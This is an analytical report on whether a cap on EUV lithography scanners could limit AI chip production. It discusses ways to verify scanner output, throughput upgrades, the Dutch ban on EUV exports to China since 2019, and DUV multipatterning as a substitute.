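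Pellicles, the thin films that keep particles off the masks, are an even worse guide. Fomenkov showed one surviving 10,000 wafers at 250 watts, but stronger light sources damage them more. Chen reports in *Mask Contamination* that at 400 watts, one type of pellicle ruptured after five hours and another lasted 13. Five hours allows about 375 passes at Patel's rate. SemiWiki cites a report that pellicles, which cost over $10,000 each, need replacing every three or four days. That would be roughly 5,000 to 6,500 passes if a scanner used the same mask throughout.

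Mitsui Chemicals (2023) planned to introduce tougher pellicles, made of carbon nanotubes, in 2025 or 2026. TSMC makes its own pellicles, which it says last four times as long as commercial ones. TSMC also reports that it has run EUV masks without pellicles and developed a dry method of cleaning the masks. A fab that works this way could make any number of passes without buying pellicles.

### Masks and photoresist

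Masks show which designs a fab prints but not how many wafers, because a chipmaker can use one design's set of masks for many thousands of wafers. Masks also pick up particles, but not at a predictable rate. Chen cites an ASML target of one added particle per 10,000 wafers, a Micron assumption of one per 20,000, and an earlier report from SK hynix of up to one a day. Mask records could help inspectors see how much of a fab's capacity goes to AI chips, but the designs are among the most valuable secrets of the fab's customers.

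Photoresist is a more useful measure because a fab applies a fresh coat for every EUV pass. Consumption therefore follows the number of wafer passes rather than running hours or the amount of light used. The suppliers are independent of ASML, and their sales records could reveal a chipmaker that bought far more resist than its declared passes required. The type of resist also limits the range of workable doses, which makes it harder to lie about the dose.

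Inspectors would still have to measure how much resist a fab uses per wafer, because resist is expensive and chipmakers try to waste less of it. A fab that cut its use per wafer by a fifth could coat 25 per cent more wafers with the same supply. Stockpiles matter less over a year than over a month, since resist has a limited shelf life.

### How much could go unnoticed

Combining indicators helps only if their errors have different causes. Tin and hydrogen use both depend on how long the light source runs, so measuring both adds little. Laser pulses, photoresist and electricity are a better combination, because an owner who wanted to hide extra passes would have to falsify records from a laser, a chemical supplier and a power meter, and keep them consistent.

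No published study measures how accurately these indicators would predict wafer passes, so the next table is an illustration. It assumes that each indicator has a typical error of 15 per cent and that the errors are independent. The combined error is then 15 per cent divided by the square root of the number of indicators. Inspectors investigate when their estimate exceeds the declared figure by more than twice the combined error, which would happen by chance for about one accurate report in forty. The last two columns show how much output would be hidden if every owner in the world under-reported its use by that margin.

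| Indicators used | Combined error | Excess that could go unnoticed | Equivalent number of scanners | Gigawatts of AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 30% | 94 | 27 |
| Two | 11% | 21% | 67 | 19 |
| Three | 9% | 17% | 54 | 16 |
| Three, each with an error of 5% | 3% | 6% | 18 | 5 |

A country with 50 scanners could hide the output of eight or nine under the third row, and that of about three under the fourth. Getting from 15 to 5 per cent would require calibration. Inspectors would watch a sample of scanners for a day or two, count the wafers, and work out how many pulses and how much resist and electricity each pass uses. They would have to repeat this after every field upgrade or major change of process.

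Checking more scanners in a fab largely cancels out random errors, but a false dose declared for all its machines would still distort every pulse count in the same direction. A sealed wafer counter on each scanner would measure use better than any of these combinations, with the other indicators as a check against tampering.

The room for cheating also depends on how busy a scanner is. An owner who declares 40 wafers an hour on a machine that could print 100 could hide far more production than one who runs it near its limit. The extra wafers would have to pass through the fab's other machines, so a large increase would leave evidence outside the scanner.

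### What usage data would reveal

Counts of wafer passes are commercially sensitive because outsiders can use them to estimate production. If a chipmaker reported 2 million EUV passes a month on a process with 20 EUV layers, its rivals would learn that it was making about 100,000 wafers a month. Customers could use that figure when negotiating prices, and investors could spot a fall in orders before the company announced it. Data on dose and field layout would reveal more, because the dose is related to how well a process works and the layout indicates the size of a chip that may not yet be on sale.

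ASML already handles some of this information. It describes an engineer in Arizona who diagnoses faults by examining scanners' data remotely, while "respecting the sensitive nature of their information". Its lithography machines together produce data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators. Inspectors would need only a few totals per scanner, and the parties could publish them by country after a delay of several months.

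Publishing only national totals would not hide every company's output. Taiwan's total would be close to TSMC's. In South Korea, Samsung and SK hynix could each subtract their own passes from the total to learn the other's. Inspectors could instead keep the totals confidential and announce only whether each company had stayed within its limit. But if the cap were tight enough to constrain production, most chipmakers would produce close to their limits, and anyone who knew those limits would know roughly how much they made.

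The most detailed records could stay in the fab. Each day, the chipmaker would send the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. If a dispute arose, inspectors could read the relevant logs on site and confirm that nobody had rewritten them. The fingerprint would not reveal a log that was false from the start, so inspectors would still have to check the logs against the sealed wafer counter, the laser and the resist supply.

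## How chip output grows when no new scanners are delivered

A chipmaker that reports every wafer pass honestly can still make more AI computing power each year with the same scanners. The number of scanners is only one term in the calculation:

AI computing power made per year = scanners × throughput × hours run ÷ passes per wafer × good chips per wafer × performance per chip

The formula assumes that a fixed share of passes goes to AI chips, but chipmakers could also shift capacity from phone chips to AI chips. Whether limiting scanners limits output depends on how fast the other five terms are changing and whether the parties can control them.

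### Faster models and field upgrades

ASML raises the throughput of its scanners with almost every model. ASML's report for 2019 describes an increase from 125 wafers an hour to 170 with the NXE:3400C. Its successor, the NXE:3600D, is rated at only 160, but ASML measured that at a 50% higher dose, so the newer machine is faster in practice. The current NXE:3800E reaches 230.

In July 2025 ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said that customers would add about 30 per cent more EUV capacity that year than in 2024 with about the same number of new scanners, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He seems to have been comparing the capacity added in each year, not total installed capacity. Capping deliveries at the 2024 level would have done little to prevent that increase.

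ASML expects a similar effect in 2027. It plans to deliver 30 per cent more low-NA scanners than in 2026, and its finance chief, Dassen, said these will add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The average new scanner will therefore be nearly 12 per cent faster (1.45 ÷ 1.30). ASML is running out of the Zeiss optics for the NXE:3600D, so from 2027 it will build almost only the NXE:3800E and a faster successor, the NXE:3800F.

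Field upgrades add capacity without the delivery of new scanners. ASML shipped many NXE:3800Es in 2024 and 2025 below full speed and later upgraded them in customers' fabs to 220 wafers an hour. According to AllMind, ASML had completed most of these upgrades by July 2025. A register that listed only each scanner's model and location would not have shown the change.

Upgrades are also a growing business. ASML's sales of services and field upgrades rose by 26 per cent in 2025, to €8.2 billion. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the increase to the larger installed base, heavier use of scanners by some customers, and more upgrades of EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) expected these sales to grow by over 30 per cent in 2026. Upgrades pushed sales about €300 million above the company's forecast for the second quarter and were surprisingly strong again in the third, according to trend.at's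 *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). The totals include repairs and work on DUV scanners, so they don't measure how much EUV throughput customers bought.

Many of the upgrades are now mainly software. Dassen said that they take little machine time and improve productivity instantly. ASML could sell such an upgrade without shipping any parts, so customs records would not show it.

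### Brighter light sources

The largest planned gain comes from the light source. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, while its most powerful industrial source today produces 600 watts. Evertiq (2026) reports that the company expects a scanner to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220. Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's light source technology, said the new source could sustain 1,000 watts under the conditions customers require.

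The extra power comes from stronger laser pulses and a faster stream of tin droplets. The laser also shapes each droplet more carefully before the main pulse. *EUV Lithography* (heise online) gives a figure of 300,000 laser shots a second, or three instead of two for each of the 100,000 droplets. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML projects throughput will eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

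A rise from 220 to 330 wafers per hour is a gain of 50 per cent at ASML's standard dose. Fabs that use higher doses are slower today but could gain more, because exposure takes up a larger part of each wafer's time in the machine. If exposure took up nearly all of that time, throughput would rise almost in proportion to power, by up to 67 per cent.

Existing scanners will benefit only if ASML can retrofit them with the new source, or at least with some of its improvements. ASML designs its machines in modules so that it can upgrade them at customers' sites, and in 2025 it was spending research money on making installed EUV scanners more productive. But the mirrors, masks and pellicles would have to withstand the extra heat, and the stages would have to move faster to keep up.

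Upgrades of this kind are easier to notice than software upgrades. Hummler, the lead engineer for the NXE:3800E's light source, credits the source's higher power to a better droplet generator, a stronger carbon dioxide laser, an improved collector and better control of the plasma. The first three are physical modules that a register could track.

### High-NA scanners and larger masks

High-NA scanners could also increase output, because one High-NA exposure can replace several low-NA exposures in some layers. This reduces the number of scanners needed only if High-NA machines are fast enough compared with low-NA ones. ASML said in 2025 that its EXE:5200B, the High-NA model for volume production, could process at least 175 wafers an hour, but Bits&Chips reports 135 an hour in acceptance tests in 2026. The two figures may be for different exposure doses.

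| What one High-NA pass replaces | High-NA wafers per hour | Equivalent number of low-NA scanners at 230 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One low-NA pass | 135 | 0.6 |
| Three low-NA passes | 135 | 1.8 |
| Four low-NA passes | 175 | 3.0 |

A High-NA scanner therefore does the work of between about half a standard scanner and three standard scanners, depending on what it prints. If a delivery cap counted both types equally, chipmakers would have a reason to order High-NA machines for the layers where each one replaces the most standard scanners.

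High-NA scanners are less suited to large chips because their optics shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of eight in one direction instead of four. Each exposure therefore covers only half the usual field, or about 430 square millimetres. Today's largest AI processors measure about 800 square millimetres, so a High-NA scanner has to print each one as two halves from two masks and join them accurately, which is called stitching. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* notes that stitching slows the scanner and creates a seam where defects are likely.

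In September 2026 ASML and TSMC started an industry initiative to remove this limit by doubling the length of the mask, from 6 by 6 inches to 6 by 12. *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Samsung and Intel support the change. A longer mask restores the full field, so the scanner can print the largest chips in one piece and cover the wafer in half as many sweeps. *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools* (Nellis) reports that ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, expects productivity to rise by 40 per cent. Output does not double, because the scanner still has to expose the same area of wafer and saves only the time it would have spent stopping, turning and starting again between fields.

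The gain is years away. TSMC (2026) gives target dates of 2031 for a pilot line and 2033 for advanced production. Mask makers would need new equipment, and ASML would have to build scanners that accept the larger format. There are still so few High-NA machines that a delivery freeze starting soon would leave hardly any scanners to benefit.

### Hours, layers, yield and design

Chipmakers can also run their scanners for longer, but this gain has a firm limit. A fab that raised its scanners' running time from the industry average of 80 per cent to Patel's figure of 90 per cent would make 12.5 per cent more passes. Running them every hour of the year would add only another 11 per cent. High-NA scanners have more room to improve because they were available for work only 84 per cent of the time in July 2026. Bits&Chips reports a long-term target of 93 per cent.

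TSMC reduced the number of EUV passes per wafer between its first 3-nanometre process and the next version, but in DRAM the number is rising. Memory makers now use a single EUV exposure for some layers that once took several DUV steps, and Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) records that the two generations now expanding fastest use more EUV layers. These layers take up scanner time but also help fit more data on each wafer, so the passes needed for a given amount of memory rise more slowly than the number of layers.

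Improvements in yield are also limited. If 75 per cent of a fab's chips already work, higher yields can increase its output of working chips by at most a third. Chipmakers rarely publish their yields, so outsiders cannot measure how fast yields are improving.

Performance per chip has no comparable limit in sight, but computing power per wafer is what matters under a cap. A designer who doubles a chip's performance by doubling its area halves the number that fit on a wafer, so the scanners produce no more computing power than before. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips do 40 per cent more computation per watt each year. Computing power per wafer grows at the same rate if the power drawn by a wafer's worth of chips stays constant, and faster if that power rises.

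### A fixed fleet over five years

If ASML delivers no new scanners and the 314 in operation run 90 per cent of the time at 75 passes an hour, they make about 186 million passes a year. If upgrades and better use of dose raise the average to 110 passes an hour, they make 272 million, or 47 per cent more. The increase is equivalent to adding 147 scanners, about three years of deliveries at the 2025 rate. The planned light source alone could provide this increase, since a 50 per cent gain would raise 75 passes an hour to about 112.

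The next table adds the other changes one after another, starting from Patel's estimate of 2 million passes per gigawatt of AI chips. It assumes that fabs add two EUV layers to each 3-nanometre-class logic wafer and two to each DRAM wafer, which raises the requirement to 2.45 million passes. It then assumes that logic yield improves by a quarter and that owners retire one scanner in ten. The layer counts, yield and retirements are illustrations, not forecasts. As before, the scanners print only AI chips and their memory.

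| Cumulative change after five years | Gigawatts of AI chips a year | Computing power made per year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 93 | 1.0 |
| Throughput rises from 75 to 110 passes an hour | 136 | 1.5 |
| Logic and DRAM each need two more EUV layers | 111 | 1.2 |
| Logic yield improves by a quarter | 123 | 1.3 |
| One scanner in ten retires | 111 | 1.2 |
| Chips do 40 per cent more computation per watt each year | 111 | 6.4 |

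In this example, extra layers and retired machines cancel more than half of the gain from faster scanners, so annual chip output measured in gigawatts rises by only a fifth. But the computing power made each year grows more than sixfold, almost entirely because the chips become more efficient. Even if efficiency improved by only 20 per cent a year, computing power would triple.

A sixfold increase in five years is about 45 per cent a year. The computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown much faster, by a factor of about 2.5 each year. A freeze on scanner deliveries could therefore slow this growth considerably once scanner capacity became the main limit.

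Wear is unlikely to slow growth much more than assumed in the table. ASML says that a well-maintained scanner can last for decades, and a cap would make each machine more valuable, so owners would pay to keep old ones running. The efficiency gain is less certain. Part of it came from moving to newer processes, and a shortage of scanners could delay such moves. But a shortage would also encourage designers to get more out of every wafer.

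### Rules for upgrades under a cap

The simplest remedy is to count upgrades against the delivery cap. Suppose a new scanner processes 230 wafers an hour and the parties allow 48 such machines a year. An upgrade that raises an existing scanner's throughput from 220 to 330 wafers an hour adds 110, so it would count as 0.48 of a new machine. Upgrading 100 scanners this way would use up the year's allowance.

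Inspectors would need to know the hardware and software version of every scanner, which ASML already needs to know to service it. They could compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed software with that of an approved version, and check the serial numbers of new modules. Repairs would be harder to classify, because droplet generators and collectors need regular replacement and the new part is often better than the old one. The parties would have to decide how large an improvement counts as an upgrade. They would also have to register any speed that ASML has built into a machine but not yet switched on.

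A second approach would limit the combined throughput of all scanners, much as the Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships. A country limited to 10,000 wafers an hour could keep many slow machines or fewer fast ones, but once at the limit it would have to retire capacity before adding more. Inspectors would test scanners at a fixed dose and field layout, first to set a baseline and again after each upgrade. High-NA machines would need an agreed conversion factor, which would be difficult to negotiate given the range from 0.6 to 3.

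Neither rule covers the output gains that chipmakers make on their own. A standard test at a fixed dose would not have measured the part of TSMC's gains after 2019 that came from adjusting dose and photoresist. Scanners in use also run well below their rated throughput, so fabs could increase output considerably without exceeding a limit on ratings.

An output cap would cover these gains too, but it requires the most intrusive checks, such as a sealed wafer counter on every scanner. The parties would also have to give High-NA passes extra weight, because chipmakers could use one to replace several standard passes.

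| Rule | Growth it limits | Growth it misses | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count upgrades against the delivery cap | New scanners and ASML's upgrades | Changes in dose, longer hours, better chips | Software versions, new modules, ASML's sales records |
| Cap total throughput | New scanners and higher rated speeds | Changes in dose, longer hours, better chips | Standard tests of each scanner, repeated after upgrades |
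| Cap wafer passes | All increases in passes | Fewer passes per wafer, better yield, better chips | Wafers exposed by every scanner |

Under any of these rules, chipmakers would want to buy every available upgrade before the cap began. The parties could discourage this by setting the baseline at a date before negotiations became public and counting later upgrades against each owner's first allowance. They would need ASML's past service records to do so.

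Counting upgrades would be the easiest rule to start with, because ASML sells them and the brighter light source is still several years from customers' fabs. The parties could agree on how to count that source before any scanner received it. None of the three rules would limit improvements in the chips themselves. If computing power per wafer pass grew by 40 per cent a year, the parties would have to cut the passes used for AI chips by 29 per cent a year to keep annual production of computing power constant. After five years, less than a fifth of the original passes would remain.

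## The ban on EUV exports to China since 2019

Governments already impose one limit on EUV scanners by barring China from having any, and they did not seek China's agreement. The Netherlands has enforced the ban since 2019, so there are seven years of evidence on whether governments can control where the machines go and how an excluded country responds.

### From an order to a lapsed licence

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV scanner from ASML in April 2018, according to a report by the Japanese news group Nikkei. The South China Morning Post summarised the report in November 2019 in *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*. ASML has never publicly named the customer. The Dutch government gave ASML an export licence for the sale.

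Much of what outsiders know about the following year comes from Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020 and based largely on unnamed officials. The first Trump administration looked for a way to block the sale outright. American law allowed it to require a licence for many high-tech goods that other countries shipped to China, but only if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of their value. The US Commerce Department audited an EUV scanner, and one source said the scanner fell below the threshold.

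American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch. They held at least four rounds of talks, and in June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where he received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology. The Dutch government normally considers a renewal within eight weeks, but it did not renew the licence in that time.

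The public learned of the delay only in November. ASML disputed that US pressure was the cause and said the government was still processing its request for renewal. Nearly a year later, members of parliament asked what had happened to the application. The trade minister, Kaag (2020), replied in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* that the government never discusses pending applications. She made a one-time exception because this one was important, but put the answer in a confidential annex that only members could read. The ban thus began without an announcement, when a licence lapsed and the government did not replace it.

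### The law behind the ban

The rules the Dutch government used do not mention China. They start with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU automatically adds whatever the group adopts to its own list of controlled goods. The lithography entry, as given in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), covers any wafer scanner with a light source wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV scanner. An exporter of such a machine needs a licence from its national government, which may refuse. ASML says it now also needs licences for EUV systems under American law.

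The EU requirement applies to destinations outside the EU in general, including Taiwan and South Korea. The Netherlands can therefore stop any scanner from leaving, so it already has the main legal tool for a delivery cap. But Dutch law does not set quotas. Kaag (2020) explained in *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma (beiden VVD)* that officials judge each export separately and in advance.

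The Dutch government weighs each application to export chipmaking equipment against three aims, which trade minister Schreinemacher listed in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The aims are to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence in the long term, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. None of these obviously justifies refusing TSMC a scanner because the world's quota for the year is full, so a cap would probably need a new legal ground.

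The Wassenaar Arrangement would be a poor place to create a cap on leading-edge chip capacity, because China is not a member and decisions require consensus. Schreinemacher warned in 2023 that Russia, a member, could block Dutch proposals for further controls on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands instead put that equipment on a national list, using an EU provision that lets member states add controls for public security reasons. Kaag had noted that members of the World Trade Organization can defend export controls under its exception for essential security interests. Parties to a cap might rely on the same exception.

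Anyone drafting a cap would have to define the machines carefully. The EU entry of 2022 also covers scanners that resolve 45 nanometres or less, but it calculates resolution with k₁ at 0.35, which puts an immersion DUV scanner at 50 nanometres, outside the limit. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), the current version of the Dutch national list, sets k₁ at 0.25, which puts the same machine at 36 nanometres. The Dutch list also requires a licence for equipment that raises the throughput of certain DUV scanners by 1 per cent or more. That requirement could serve as a model for controlling field upgrades to EUV scanners.

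### What the ban achieved

No EUV scanner is publicly known to have reached China in the seven years of the ban. American suspicions in 2026 have not changed that, and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, told the Dutch parliament in July that the authorities had no reason to take enforcement action. Few export controls can have had better conditions, since one company makes the scanners, one government issues the main licence, and each scanner weighs 180 tonnes.

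China's chipmakers have fallen further behind Taiwan's over the same period. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, four years after TSMC began producing them. In June 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) described China's most advanced production as still 7-nanometre, while TSMC was making 2-nanometre chips. TSMC had introduced its 7-nanometre process eight years earlier. A chipmaker without EUV would be expected to get stuck at roughly this level, because TSMC introduced that process a year before commercial production with EUV scanners began.

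SMIC is trying to make more advanced chips with immersion DUV scanners. An April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

The gap in AI chips is harder to measure. According to the think tank, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, aims to have 1.6 million logic dies made in 2026, enough for 1.6 million accelerators with one die each or 800,000 with two. At 400,000 chips per gigawatt, the roughly 28 gigawatts that the world may add in 2026 would amount to about 11 million accelerators, most of them made by TSMC. Huawei's target is therefore between a fourteenth and a seventh of the world total by number. Its share of computing power should be smaller, because chips from an older process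 usually do less computation. The think tank puts China's present output at only 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the "US-led chip ecosystem", which includes Taiwan and other countries.

The EUV ban explains only part of the gap. Chinese companies also lack advanced memory and packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one accelerator, and the United States has restricted other chipmaking equipment since 2022. The single scanner that SMIC ordered would not have made it a rival to TSMC. At Patel's rate, one scanner can expose all 20 EUV layers on about 2,500 wafers a month, far too few for a large fab. The greater loss for SMIC was the experience it would have gained and the orders that might have followed.

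The ban has also not lowered the number of scanners in the world. Van Gerven reported around 2020, in *ASML "highly unlikely" to obtain EUV export license to China*, that ASML was not worried about losing Chinese orders because it expected demand for the chips to arise elsewhere. It was right, and its EUV sales rose to 48 machines in 2025 without China. If China had bought a tenth of the 314 scanners now in operation, it could make about 9 gigawatts of AI chips a year with them, but other countries would have fewer scanners because ASML cannot build enough for everyone. Unlike the ban, which changed where the capacity went, a worldwide cap would have to reduce the total.

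For several years China could also get around the ban by buying chips instead of scanners. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute says that most of them used wafers that TSMC had made and Huawei had imported before US sanctions took effect. A worldwide cap would avoid this problem because it would limit the supply of chips no matter who bought them.

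### Stockpiles and substitutes

Chinese companies responded by buying the best machines they could still get. China accounted for 36.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29.1 per cent in 2025, though it bought no EUV scanners. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers took 70 per cent of the immersion DUV scanners ASML sold in 2024, or about 90 machines worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Low and colleagues cite a count of about 180 DUV scanners imported between 2021 and 2024. If both figures are right and cover the same types of scanner, about half arrived in 2024.

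The think tank blames the timing of the controls. The United States tightened its rules in 2022, but the Netherlands did not extend its own to all the relevant DUV equipment until September 2024, so Chinese chipmakers had two years to stock up on it. They were therefore probably reacting more to the DUV restrictions they expected than to the EUV ban. Chipmakers expecting a cap on EUV scanners would have the same reason to buy early, but they could stockpile less because ASML already sells all the EUV scanners it can make.

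The ban also gave China a stronger reason to replace ASML, an effort it had already begun. Reuters reported in January 2020 that China had made catching up in chipmaking a national priority and was investing tens of billions of dollars in it. Once the licence lapsed, Chinese companies could obtain an EUV scanner only if someone in China built one, and a Chinese team has since made a prototype. ASML now lists companies "driven by the ambition of self-sufficiency" among its competitors.

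It is disputed whether the ban has slowed China more than it has spurred it. The argument that it mainly slowed China is that a replacement takes a long time to develop. An early article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that China had virtually no lithography industry and little chance of making an EUV scanner in the foreseeable future. The prototype makes that forecast look too confident, but it does not produce chips in volume. Low and colleagues expect Chinese EUV scanners to enter large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s, based on how long ASML took. China would then have gone nearly twenty years without EUV production. Without the ban, an imported scanner might also have helped Chinese engineers copy the technology.

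One argument that the ban mainly spurred China to develop its own scanners is that it changed chipmakers' incentives. SMIC wanted to buy from ASML in 2018. With ASML's machines in its fabs, it would have had little reason to spend years helping a Chinese toolmaker improve worse ones, and it would have stayed dependent on ASML for parts and service. A commercial scanner requires long cooperation between toolmaker and chipmaker, as Low and colleagues stress, and the ban gave Chinese toolmakers customers with no better option.

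To limit this effect, CSET had proposed that governments deny China the machines but let most Chinese customers keep importing advanced chips, so that China would remain dependent on imports. The United States later restricted AI chips too, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept expensive domestic ones.

So far the evidence supports the first side, because China still has no EUV production and its leading process has not advanced beyond 7 nanometres since 2022. But any harm from spurring a competitor would come later. If the ban brings a commercial Chinese scanner forward from 2045 to 2038, the United States and its allies lose seven years of control, starting in 2038. A government that cares mostly about AI chips made in the next decade should therefore judge the ban more favourably than one that wants to control chipmaking into the 2040s.

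### How an agreed cap would differ

The ban has stopped deliveries, which is a good sign for a delivery cap because both depend on ASML shipping only what the Dutch government allows. But enforcing the ban has not required anyone to measure the output of working scanners, control upgrades to EUV machines, or persuade a country with a hundred scanners to stop buying more. An agreed cap would also differ from the ban in whose consent it needs, what each side gives up, who admits inspectors, and how much a country gains by building its own machines.

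The ban needed Dutch but not Chinese consent, and it cost the Dutch little. ASML expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 with or without the EUV licence. The Dutch have resisted more expensive restrictions. In November 2026 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the MATCH Act went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the act passes, the government may consider countermeasures with the EU, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). A worldwide cap would cut ASML's sales of its most valuable product, so Dutch cooperation with the ban is weak evidence that the Netherlands would support a cap.

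China received nothing in return for going without EUV scanners, and the countries that excluded it accepted no limit on their own. In 2024 a member of the Tweede Kamer complained that the burden was unfairly shared, because American companies had been allowed to keep selling China advanced etching machines after Washington pressed the Dutch to withhold EUV. An agreed cap would also restrict chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. This would make it fairer to China, but those countries would give up growth that the ban allows. China would also want guarantees that any scanners promised under the agreement would arrive, since the one SMIC ordered in 2018 never did, even though ASML had a valid licence.

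The Dutch government enforces the ban by controlling what leaves the Netherlands, so it needs no inspections in China. China has no duty to show anyone its fabs, so foreign analysts have to estimate its output indirectly. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, multiplied its estimate of scanners sold to China by their rated throughput. Under an agreement to register scanners, China would have to declare all of its scanners, including any it built itself, and let inspectors check. This would be a large concession for a country that has kept much of its chip programme secret, and China would probably demand the same access to fabs in Taiwan and the United States.

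Under the ban, China would break no agreement by building its own EUV scanner, and it would gain a machine it otherwise lacks entirely. Under an agreed cap, the scanner would count towards China's limit, so it would add little capacity unless China could hide it. China would still have some incentive to build one, because any country might want its own technology in case the agreement collapsed.

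The size of China's share would matter too. If its share were zero, China would have no ASML service to lose, whereas even 20 scanners would give it a reason to comply. But those 20 machines would also give its engineers a working EUV scanner to study, which the ban has denied them since 2019.

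## Whether the cap must also cover immersion DUV scanners

China makes AI chips without EUV by using immersion DUV scanners to print each of the finest layers in several steps. If a cap made EUV capacity scarce everywhere, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could do the same. How much this would weaken the cap depends on how many immersion DUV scanners it takes to do the work of one EUV scanner, and on how good the resulting chips are.

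### How multipatterning works

Suppose a layer needs lines 20 nanometres wide, separated by gaps of 20 nanometres. An immersion DUV scanner cannot print this pattern in a single exposure, because the narrowest repeating lines and gaps it can print that way are 36 nanometres wide. Fabs can get around this limit in two ways.

One way to print lines too close together for a single exposure is to expose and etch the layer twice. The fab first prints every other line, which doubles the spacing to one the scanner can print. It etches these lines into a hard film under the resist, strips the resist, applies a new coat, and exposes the wafer again with a second mask to add the missing lines. A second etch completes the pattern. The weakness is alignment. If the second exposure lands 3 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres, and the electrical properties of the wires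 vary with them. Alignment errors are smaller on newer scanners. SemiAnalysis gives an error of 1.5 nanometres for the NXT:2100i, an ASML immersion model from 2022.

The other way, the spacer method, lets a thin film set the distance between lines:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nanometres apart from centre to centre, and trims them to a width of 20 nanometres.
2. It coats everything, including the sides of the mandrels, with a film 20 nanometres thick.
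3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides.
4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves behind two thin strips, called spacers, so there is now a line every 40 nanometres.
5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

If the fab uses the spacers as mandrels for a second round, each printed line becomes four. In theory, doubling reduces an immersion DUV scanner's minimum half-pitch from 36 nanometres to 18, and quadrupling reduces it to 9, which is finer than a standard EUV scanner prints in one exposure.

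The spacer method avoids the alignment problem between neighbouring lines, but it can only make long parallel lines that join in a loop around the end of each mandrel. The fab therefore needs further exposures to cut the loops and remove unwanted pieces, and these cuts have to be aligned too. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that each critical layer takes two to four immersion exposures in total, in place of one EUV exposure.

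Every additional exposure means another round of coating, baking, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, so the wafer spends longer in the fab and has another chance of picking up a defect. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip, from the transistors up to the second level of wiring, need about 19 masks without EUV and about 10 in TSMC's version with EUV. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC.

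### What SMIC and Huawei have made

Huawei is the main customer for the 7-nanometre chips that SMIC makes this way. SMIC already uses its next process, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), based on a teardown of the processor, calls it production-quality but judges N+3 unsuitable for large AI chips because yields would be too low. An analysis reposted in the online forum *Chinese semiconductor thread II* describes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometre process, well short of the density that TSMC and Samsung reach at 5 nanometres, although people often call it a 5-nanometre process.

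A phone chip can succeed where an AI chip fails because defects land at random, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. A simple model gives the share of chips without any:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

SemiAnalysis, as cited by Tom's Hardware, put the defect density of SMIC's 7-nanometre process near 0.14, about double that of TSMC's 5- and 6-nanometre processes.

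| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.07 (TSMC) | Yield at 0.14 (SMIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 100 mm² | 93% | 87% |
| Large AI processor | 800 mm² | 57% | 33% |

SMIC's disadvantage is small for phone chips but large for AI chips. Chipmakers can sell some defective AI chips with the faulty parts switched off, so real yields may be higher than the modelled ones. But the American Enterprise Institute estimates that the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometre process could be as low as 20 per cent.

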